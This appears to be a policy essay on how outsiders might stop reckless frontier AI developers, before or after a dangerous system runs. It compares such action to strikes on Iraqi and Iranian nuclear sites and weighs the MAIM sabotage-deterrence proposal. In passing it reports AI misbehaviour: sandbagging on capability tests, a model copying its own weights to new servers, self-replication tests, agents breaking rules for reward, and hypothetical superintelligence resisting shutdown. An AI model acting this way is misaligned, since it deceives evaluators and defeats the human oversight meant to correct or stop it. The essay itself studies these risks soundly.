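# Stopping reckless AI developers before or after a dangerous system is running

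## The two points at which a dangerous AI project can be stopped

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. The leading ones work in the United States and China. Many researchers worry that a frontier developer will build a system it cannot control. People outside the developer could intervene at two points. Preventive containment means stopping or delaying a dangerous system before anyone builds it or puts it to use. Reactive containment means detecting, limiting and shutting down a misaligned system that is already running. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

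An AI system can become misaligned even if nobody means harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin stayed in the same place throughout training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot, because it had earned its rewards by learning to go there, which nobody had meant to teach it.

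In a game this does no harm. The fear is about far more capable systems and, at the extreme, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A mistaken aim in such a system could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct or shut down the AI. Experts disagree sharply about how likely that is. Some, as Bengio and colleagues report, think even human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the trouble in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

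### One project, from chips to spread

A company that wants to train a model more capable than any in existence first needs compute, the chips and computing time used for training and running AI systems. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

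A purchase on that scale is hard to hide, because few companies can make the chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments could track chips much as they track enriched uranium, and that satellites would easily detect an undeclared data centre. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. Tracking chips is also becoming a less reliable way to find dangerous projects. Developers can now spread one training run over several data centres, and a latecomer can cheaply copy much of a leader's ability through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, however, it does not by itself produce a model more capable than the best existing ones.

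Training produces the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. When training ends, an outsider knows roughly how much computing was used but very little about what the model can do. The developer does not know much more, because new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably and its staff have to find them by testing.

Next the company uses the model internally, perhaps long before any release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use brings none of the user reports, press coverage and independent analysis that follow a public release, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to publish. The internal version may well be riskier, too. Companies often run "helpful-only" models for research, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have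 permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculative, that companies will tend to discover the flaws of such systems only after something has failed.

AI developers do disclose some information. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed test results, including a large jump in hacking ability (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). Kwon and Casper draw a comparison with American nuclear plants, where the regulator's inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

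The project could also suddenly speed up during internal use. Fully automated AI research would mean AI systems designing their successors with little or no human input. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine ten thousand copies of an AI researcher that works at a hundred times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, an inspector who came annually would find a decade's worth of change at each visit. It is uncertain how close this is, but developers are aiming for it. Kwon and Casper quote OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

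Containment after release depends heavily on how the company releases the system. If it keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, it can withdraw the service, but once it publishes the weights for download, nobody can recall them.

Loss of control could happen at any time once the system is acting in the world, whether inside or outside the company. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the system can undermine human control, it tends to do so, and people have put it where it has the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot has few such opportunities, but a system with access to cloud computing accounts could obtain more machines and copy its own weights onto them.

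The evidence on that last step has changed quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably complete key parts of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. By October, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models had completed the whole process in simplified tests run by Anthropic, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The tests left out some security steps, which made the task easier than it would be in the real world. Anthropic still thought that small models might be only months from copying themselves onto small devices, and ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes it as saying that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down".

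What an outsider can do changes along the way:

| Stage | Measures open to an outsider | Kind of containment |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centre | Refuse or license chip sales; inspect, sabotage or attack the site | Preventive |
| Training | Order a halt; interrupt or degrade the training run | Preventive |
| Trained, not yet in use | Order the developer to lock away or delete the weights | Preventive |
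| Internal use | Demand test results; cut the system's permissions; shut it down | Borderline |
| Release | Have the service withdrawn; published weights stay out | Reactive, if the system is misaligned |
| Loss of control and spread | Isolate machines, cut power or networks, hunt for copies | Reactive |

### Where the line falls

Switching off a trained but unreleased model, such as Mythos in the weeks before its release, can be preventive or reactive. If the weights sit unused on a disk, an order to delete them is preventive. Once the company's engineers have given the model real work and real permissions, the system is running, and shutting it down because it has begun to misbehave is reactive. Both orders concern the same weights, but in the second case the system has had a chance to act, so whoever gives the order has to ask whether those weights are still the only copy. If the model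 is in use and nobody has yet seen anything wrong, the order is a precaution against a running system, and it counts here as preventive only with respect to the release it forestalls.

Off-switches are also hard to classify. Engineers could build chips that disable themselves on a signal, but they would have to do so years ahead. Such a switch is still reactive containment, because it would act on a system that is already running.

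Military writers draw a similar-sounding distinction. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the United States Air Force, defines a pre-emptive attack as one launched in the belief that the enemy is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A preventive attack responds to a threat that may arise later, usually because the enemy is growing stronger. The classic example is Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq. International law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence, but usually not preventive ones.

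A strike on a data centre where training has barely begun would be preventive in this sense. A strike hours before a dangerous system went live looks closer to pre-emption, but the term fits poorly because the law of self-defence concerns an enemy's attack, and a careless developer doesn't intend to attack anyone. Preventive containment is much broader than military action, since refusing an export licence or passing a law can also delay a dangerous system.

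### Who might be reckless, and who might step in

A reckless developer is a company or state that builds frontier AI without safeguards adequate to the danger. Its leaders may be capable and well-meaning but afraid of losing a race. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a more than ten percent chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

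Who can step in depends on where the developer is. A government can use courts, police and regulators against a company on its own soil. To stop a company abroad, it has to persuade that company's government to act, or else withhold chips or resort to sabotage. If the developer is a state, there is no higher authority to stop it. A group of states could bind its members by treaty and put pressure on those who stay out. Hendrycks and colleagues propose instead that rival states hold one another back by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

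Other developers have the least authority but may have the most knowledge, and they can recognise warning signs and pass them on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection already relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators.

Outsiders have a stake in this because a loss of control need not stay with the developer that caused it. A little arithmetic shows how far the total danger depends on the least careful project. Suppose ten developers each run some independent chance of a loss of control that reaches everyone. Nine are careful, with a chance of 0.1 percent each, and one is careless, with a chance of 10 percent. (The figures are invented.) The chance that at least one of them fails is

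$$1 - (0.999)^9 \times 0.9 \approx 10.8\%.$$

If the nine careful developers halve their risk, the total risk falls only to about 10.4 percent, but if the careless one becomes as careful as the rest, it falls to about 1 percent. This calculation assumes that a single failure is enough to cause disaster and that nobody contains it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this may be true of a sufficiently powerful system. For weaker systems, the calculation overestimates the risk, and reactive containment is most likely to work on them.

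### Two ways to be wrong

An outsider who steps in early may act against a project that would have been harmless, but one who waits may be too late to stop a harmful one. Policymakers face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." Acting early can entrench measures that do not work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

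The first error, stopping a harmless project, loses whatever good the system would have done, in medicine or science for instance, and if the early action was an attack, it may kill people or start a war. This error is also hard to recognise afterwards, because nobody can examine a system that was never built. A government that stopped a harmless project has much the same evidence to point to as one that averted a disaster. The second error, failing to stop a dangerous project early, will be obvious, but perhaps only when it is too late to correct.

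Evidence is weak early on. Before training ends there is no finished system to test, and tests of a finished system can be misleading. Models now regularly recognise that they are being tested, and in some experiments they scored lower on tests of ability when researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it seems. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Rendall and colleagues add that politicians without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

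Waiting until a dangerous system is running provides better evidence of the danger but makes the system harder to stop. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not always shut it down. A superintelligent system could spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade people to leave it on, or break into critical systems to gain something to bargain with. They conclude that the only chance to stop such a system would come before it reached superintelligence. Nobody has yet built one, but lesser versions of the behaviour have already appeared. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model given the opportunity copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own weights. Outside the laboratory, Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break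 rules in pursuit of reward. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail altogether if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

In RAND's account, the case for striking first depends on how certain the threat is and how much better it is to act now than to wait. With AI, the advantage of acting now tends to be greatest while the project is still a building full of chips, but the threat is most certain after the system has done something alarming. The best compromise seems to be the period of internal use, when there is a working system to examine and its weights are probably still on machines that one company controls. Outsiders see least during this period, which strengthens the case for disclosure and inspection.

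### Four tests

Four tests apply to any attempt at containment, early or late. One is escalation risk, the chance that a measure sets off a conflict that worsens or spreads, possibly as far as war. A court order against a domestic company carries little of this risk, but a missile strike on a rival's data centre carries a great deal, especially when both countries have nuclear weapons, as Rendall and colleagues note of the United States and China.

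A measure is legitimate if it rests on law or on consent that others recognise. Legitimacy matters practically as well as morally. According to RAND, Israel decided not to strike Egypt first in October 1973 because the political harm would have outweighed a considerable military advantage.

To stop a project, a government needs both the means to act and the knowledge of where to aim. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that no data centre above ground can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. But a government that can destroy a data centre may still not know whether the weights have left it.

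A measure may take effect only after the harm is irreversible. This risk depends on both when the measure begins and how long it takes to work. A chip embargo that takes years to have an effect may come too late even if a government imposes it before the first training run. A shutdown order that takes minutes could still be in time after the system has started to misbehave, provided that the weights are all in one place.

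## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved: Iraq and Iran

No government is known to have bombed a data centre to stop a dangerous AI system. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Iraq is the best-documented case, because scientists who worked on its programme later described what happened after Israel bombed it. Iran is the most recent case, and the attacks there have ranged from malware to open war.

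A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or roughly 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from the 0.7 percent found in nature to about 90 percent, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of fast centrifuges. Attackers therefore tend to target reactors and centrifuge halls.

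### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s took less than two minutes to destroy Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq that had not yet started up. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, defended the attack days later by saying that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it, a policy that became known as the Begin doctrine (*Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

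Israel had reason to be suspicious. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, quotes Saddam Hussein calling the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and reports that in 1979 Saddam ordered Iraq's scientists to build one. It is much less clear that this reactor would have given it to him. France had refused to sell Iraq a type that makes plutonium efficiently and supplied a research reactor instead. Estimates of what it could produce differed by a factor of eight:

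| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | about 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | about 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French officials | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | about 8 kg | 7.5 months |

Five kilograms is enough only for a very sophisticated bomb, which Iraq may not have been able to make. A cruder design would have taken longer.

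Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium without anyone noticing. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were due every two to four weeks. Reiter writes that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods. If the diversion had been noticed, France could have cut off the fuel. Critics of the inspections pointed out that Iraq could keep inspectors away, as it did for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, although some French technicians stayed during that time.

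*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes from new Iraqi sources that the strike set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Before the attack, Iraq's pursuit of a bomb had been "both directionless and disorganized", according to the study (quoted by USC Dornsife).

In Reiter's account, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, in September 1981, two years after the regime had imprisoned him, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. (The journalist Bob Woodward, cited in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, puts the number of people at 5,000.) Iraq also hid the programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq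 had promised not to build nuclear weapons, so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the real work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their facilities and to hide the heat they gave off.

Reiter thinks Iraq was already trying to get a bomb through Osirak. Braut-Hegghammer disagrees, arguing in a policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), that the reactor was meant to give Iraqi scientists the know-how they would need if Iraq later obtained a better reactor free of inspection. Both conclude that the strike made Iraq try harder to get a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer judges that by 1991 Iraq was on the verge of being able to build one. Jafar had expected to have enough enriched uranium for the first bomb by 1993 or 1994.

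Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq never built a nuclear weapon. Jeremy Tamsett, whose case Reiter considers the best argued on that side, argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it ran into engineering problems it could not solve in time. France then declined to rebuild Osirak. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, similarly argues that after the attack on Osirak and Israel's 2007 bombing of a reactor in Syria, both countries' programmes stalled for much longer than the physical damage alone would explain. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay in Iraq at as much as 15 years.

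Reiter answers that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 in any case, because its scientists had not yet worked out how to build one around the plutonium or uranium. This seems right about 1991, but it does not settle how far Iraq would have got later with Osirak still standing. Braut-Hegghammer's account is consistent with both views, since a larger effort on a harder route could finish either sooner or later than a half-hearted one on an easier route. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. No one planning the raid in 1981 could have counted on Saddam invading Kuwait nine years later. If he had waited to invade until he had a bomb, the strike would probably now look like a mistake.

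### Condemnation, and how little it cost

Condemnation was quick and nearly universal. Ronald Reagan criticised the attack, and on 19 June 1981 the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously passed Resolution 487. The resolution condemned the strike as a violation of the UN Charter, held that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to the IAEA, but it imposed no sanctions. Israel did not open the sites, and The Times of Israel reported that an Iraqi official was still demanding compensation years later.

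Farley, in *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, argues that the condemnation had little long-term effect and that the raid gradually became respectable. Other attackers seem to have expected something similar. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation did not deter states from attacking. States attacked when they thought the other side might use a bomb or become more aggressive once it had one.

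### Sixteen attacks

In *Attacking the Atom*, the same two political scientists (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) also studied whether such attacks work. They looked at 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, from Allied raids during the Second World War to Israel's strike on Syria. They counted any state's use of force meant to delay another country's bomb, and analysed peacetime strikes separately from raids during an ongoing war.

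Peacetime strikes delayed the targeted programmes only modestly. Wartime raids achieved less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the United States and its allies failed to bomb some of Iraq's nuclear facilities because they did not know about them.

The favourable half of this finding rests on very few cases. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, written a year later, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Both countries had put their key facilities in one place and depended on foreign suppliers, who could refuse to help them rebuild. Fuhrmann and Kreps warned that Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild quickly.

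Kreps and Fuhrmann also point out that the successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least justification.

Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that timing matters so much because a country's response to an attack depends on how developed its nuclear industry is. A country with hardly any nuclear industry may give up after a strike, because starting again is too expensive and suppliers are nervous. A country that can already make its own nuclear material has more to lose by giving up and can rebuild faster, and an attack gives its leaders a new reason to want a deterrent. Iran was in this second group, and she expected that attacking it could speed up its acquisition of a bomb. She drew this hypothesis from a handful of cases, and later attacks on Iran have provided a rough test of it.

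### Stuxnet and the sabotage of Natanz

The campaign against Iran began covertly with Stuxnet, malware that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel. Around 2009 it got into the control systems at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and made centrifuges spin at speeds that wrecked them. The usual estimate is that it destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, likewise puts the share at about 11 percent of the centrifuges that the malware could have affected.

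Estimates differ on how long the delay was. American officials told reporters that the wider sabotage effort had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Sceptics noted that Iran soon replaced the broken machines and that its output of enriched uranium kept rising. The two views are compatible if Iran would have expanded faster without the sabotage, but nobody can observe how fast that would have been.

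In April 2021 a bomb destroyed the plant's power supply and damaged thousands of centrifuges, in an attack widely attributed to Israeli intelligence. Iran responded by restricting inspectors' access, and within days it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet. The sabotage was probably not the only cause, because Iran was negotiating with other powers at the time and may have wanted more leverage. Four years later, the uranium enriched to 60 percent had become the main worry.

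### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear and military sites. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The American government said the strikes had set the programme back by around two years, but the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of a few months in a leaked assessment. Israeli intelligence thought the programme was damaged but not destroyed. Iran first called the damage superficial and later conceded that it was serious.

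There is now little dispute about the physical damage. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of the Iranian enrichment plants known to be working, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports. Iran has not disclosed what became of this uranium, which is most of the way to weapons grade, and a year and a half after the strikes the IAEA still cannot account for it.

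Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025, it told the agency about a new one at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November 2026 in which the agency said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

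By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had not touched (IAEA, 2025). But they have never got back into the bombed sites, and in the three months before the IAEA board's meeting of November 2026 they inspected only the Bushehr power station. Iran's stated reason for restricting inspections is that the United States sits on the board and could use whatever inspectors learn to choose targets for further attacks. That reason is convenient for a government with something to hide, but any government that foreign powers have just bombed and are threatening to bomb again could reasonably fear this, even if it had nothing to hide.

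Fighting resumed on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Hürriyet Daily News reports that some nuclear sites were hit, but The Jerusalem Post reports no major strikes on them since June 2025. Iran has retaliated well beyond Israel, firing on an American air base in Qatar in 2025 and reportedly attacking targets across the Gulf in the current war. The IAEA (2026) reported that in May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, forcing the station to rely on diesel generators. The attack on Osirak provoked no comparable retaliation, partly because Iraq was already fighting Iran.

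Diplomacy has not recovered the uranium either. In June 2026 the two governments signed an initial deal. American officials said that it would require Iran at least to dilute its stock, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Within days the governments disagreed about what the deal meant. The IAEA's chief said that it gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said that there were no such plans, Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. After the 1981 attack on Iraq, by contrast, the Security Council had censured the attacker. In November Iran ruled out sending its uranium abroad, International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay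 in the country* (2026) reported, and talks were deadlocked.

It is still unknown whether the strikes have brought an Iranian bomb closer. On the first day of the bombing, Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) predicted that many in Tehran would urge a redoubled effort. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that Iran's position just short of a bomb had failed to protect it, and that from 2023 to 2025 its security declined as its nuclear capability grew. An Iranian leader could conclude from this either that stopping well short of a bomb is safer or that finishing one is. Iran denies wanting a bomb, and inspectors have no access to check. The strikes clearly reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium at its known plants and left the rest of the world knowing less about the programme.

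### How far a data centre resembles a reactor

Like Osirak, today's data centres are large buildings above ground. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the centres and their power supplies are visible, which makes computing power one of the easier things to monitor. An attacker would probably find targets more easily than the Allies did in Iraq in 1991. This advantage might last for only one strike, though. Iraq dispersed its programme after 1981, and AI developers can already spread a training run over several sites. An attacker would also need to know which of many similar buildings held the dangerous project. Satellite images cannot show this, whereas at Osirak French technicians could watch what Iraq was doing.

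Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, but in one respect chips are an easier target. A few trucks could carry off Iran's 440 kilograms of enriched uranium before an attack, but nobody can move a hundred thousand chips and their power supply overnight. Once training ends, however, the dangerous material is the model weights, which engineers can easily copy to another site. An attacker who struck after the weights had been copied would be in the IAEA's position at Isfahan, where inspectors could see wrecked buildings but did not know where the uranium had gone. The attacker's search would be harder in one way, because the amount of uranium is fixed, whereas any number of copies of the weights might exist.

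Rebuilding could be slow or fast, depending on suppliers. Iraq never replaced Osirak because France would not sell it another reactor, and a country that imports its chips could likewise be unable to replace them. A leading developer with several data centres would recover much sooner. MIRI points out that it could restart training from the last saved copy, and that it would be hard to sabotage hardware of different makes run by several organisations. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. The games were few and their results reflect the players' assumptions, but the results resemble what happened at Natanz after Stuxnet.

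Setting an AI developer back by a year may also achieve less than setting Iran's nuclear programme back by a year. When the developer resumes work, it can use better chips and methods that competitors have published in the meantime, so it may need less than a year to catch up. Unless the attacker restrains those competitors too, one of them may build the same dangerous system first.

Bombing a nuclear programme destroys little of the knowledge behind it. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists as well as bombing buildings in June 2025, but Iraq's experience shows how much a government can do with the experts it has left. AI knowledge is spread even more widely, across thousands of employees, published papers and stored code. Braut-Hegghammer expects an attack to be most likely to backfire against a country that has mastered the whole process of making nuclear material, and the leading American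 and Chinese AI developers resemble such countries. Osirak is a closer precedent for an attack on a newcomer, such as a government that has imported a single large cluster of chips and could not easily get another.

Most frontier developers are private companies, whereas the Iraqi and Iranian programmes belonged to the state. Outsiders can therefore ask a company's government to order it to stop, a peaceful option that Israel lacked in 1981. MIRI doubts that governments would always want to do this, because they may fear that any interference would make them lose the race. Private ownership does little to make an attack safer. A missile that hits a company's data centre still lands on another country's territory, and it also cuts off any hospitals and banks that rent computers in the same building. The company's government might then take over the project and continue it in secret with public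 money, much as Saddam did after 1981. Outside researchers would lose the limited view they now have of the company's safety work, and a government that had just been attacked would be in a greater hurry than the company was.

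## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Governments have attacked nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran to destroy programs they feared. A government can also threaten to destroy a dangerous project and hope that it never has to carry out the threat. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the great powers could use such threats to hold back one another's AI projects. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

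### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a government whose rival is nearing superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, including the government. If the rival keeps control, the government is still in danger, because the rival could use the system to design weapons that nobody else can match, such as a cyberweapon that disables a country's infrastructure or sensors that find hidden nuclear submarines. So the government has a reason to stop the project even if it cannot predict which will happen.

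Domination, however, requires a wide lead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, points out that the United States would not become supreme just by reaching superintelligence a week before China, because supremacy depends on the gap in abilities. A loss of control, by contrast, could harm everyone even in a close race.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a description of the current situation as well as a policy. They argue that AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage, so a state that bids for dominance has to assume that its rivals will disable its project before it is finished. This requires no treaty, only that governments recognise the situation they are in. They see little hope in a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. They also reject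 an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which China could detect by satellite and would act against.

There is little sign that governments see things this way. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr observes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. A threat deters only those who know about it, so the lack of open threats counts against the claim that MAIM is already in force, even if some sabotage is happening in secret.

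The threatened actions form an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which sets the project back without revealing that anyone has interfered.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

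A government would escalate only as far as it had to, and Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Their second step of escalation is stealing the rival's model weights. Theft narrows the rival's lead, but it leaves two governments holding the dangerous model instead of one, so it does not help prevent a loss of control.

### How to keep the threats from starting a war

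Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep such a standoff stable. Governments should tell one another in advance which actions they would respond to and how, so that nobody mistakes an attack on an AI project for the start of a general war. They should also put large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

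Governments should also allow inspections. A government that fears sabotage has a motive to show which of its data centres only serve customers, and inspectors could confirm this. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to check for hidden missiles. Human inspectors might steal trade secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually examine the code on site and report only whether the project complies. They admit this is speculative.

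The strangest measure is an agreement between states not to protect their largest AI projects too well. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because each feared that a well-defended opponent might risk a first strike. The AI equivalent would be an understanding not to bury data centres. Burying them would be difficult in any case. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

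This is in tension with another part of the same strategy, which asks developers to protect their model weights from terrorists and other "rogue actors". A company's security would have to keep out criminals but still let in a foreign intelligence service. That may be possible today, when the best state hackers are far more capable than anyone else, but it is hard to see how a government could write it into a security standard.

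MAIM is also meant to be temporary. Its proponents hope it would hold for some years, until governments had built enough verification to replace threats with agreements and perhaps with jointly controlled off-switches.

### Striking first instead of striking back

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would have destroyed it in return. MAD depended on weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, so that an attacker gained nothing by going first.

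Under MAIM, a government acts first by sabotaging a rival's project before it is complete, and if the sabotage works, no automatic punishment follows. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, which rested on the futility of first strikes. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja accept this description in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics. They call MAIM pre-emption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By military writers' stricter definitions, much of it would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because the threat might still be years away.

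In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD in detail. They list seven conditions that made MAD work, and they think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: a launch is an unmistakable red line, both sides can see missiles coming, they know who fired them, and everyone understands that the other six conditions hold. They think it is doubtful whether MAIM meets the remaining three, which are that each side's own weapons would survive, its counterattack would get through, and warheads don't act on their own.

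Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAD held for decades although reality often strained its assumptions, and that the case for MAIM rests on facts about AI. This is fair up to a point, since a threat can work without resembling a nuclear one, as when police deter burglars. But it means that the Cold War's peaceful end gives no reason for confidence in MAIM, which has to pass the ordinary tests of deterrence by itself.

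### Seven conditions for deterrence

Strategists distinguish two ways to deter. Deterrence by denial makes the other side expect to fail, as when a country arms a threatened ally so that an invasion would probably be beaten back. Deterrence by punishment makes the other side expect to be worse off even if it succeeds, as when governments threaten an invader with economic sanctions. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, while the threats at the top of the ladder, against things unrelated to AI, are punishment. Denial tends to be less dangerous, but it has to be very likely to work.

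David Abecassis of MIRI has drawn up seven conditions that a deterrent must meet. MAIM does poorly on most of them:

| Condition | Does MAIM meet it? |
|---|---|
| The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because general progress in AI may lead to the same place |
| The deterring state can monitor the red line | No, unless inspections begin |
| It can communicate the red line clearly | Partly |
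| It is visibly able to carry out the threat | Yes for delaying a project, no for ending one |
| It is visibly willing to carry out the threat | Plausible for covert sabotage, doubtful for missiles |
| The threatened cost outweighs what the rival hopes to gain | Not if the cost is only delay |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Probably |

Abecassis is cautious even about the last. Leaders usually dislike gambling, so a good chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them, but they may take risks they would otherwise refuse if they believe a rival is about to dominate them.

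A government may be unwilling to carry out a threat of sabotage because the target can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. An escalation ladder helps somewhat, since a government can show its resolve on the lower steps, where doing so is less risky.

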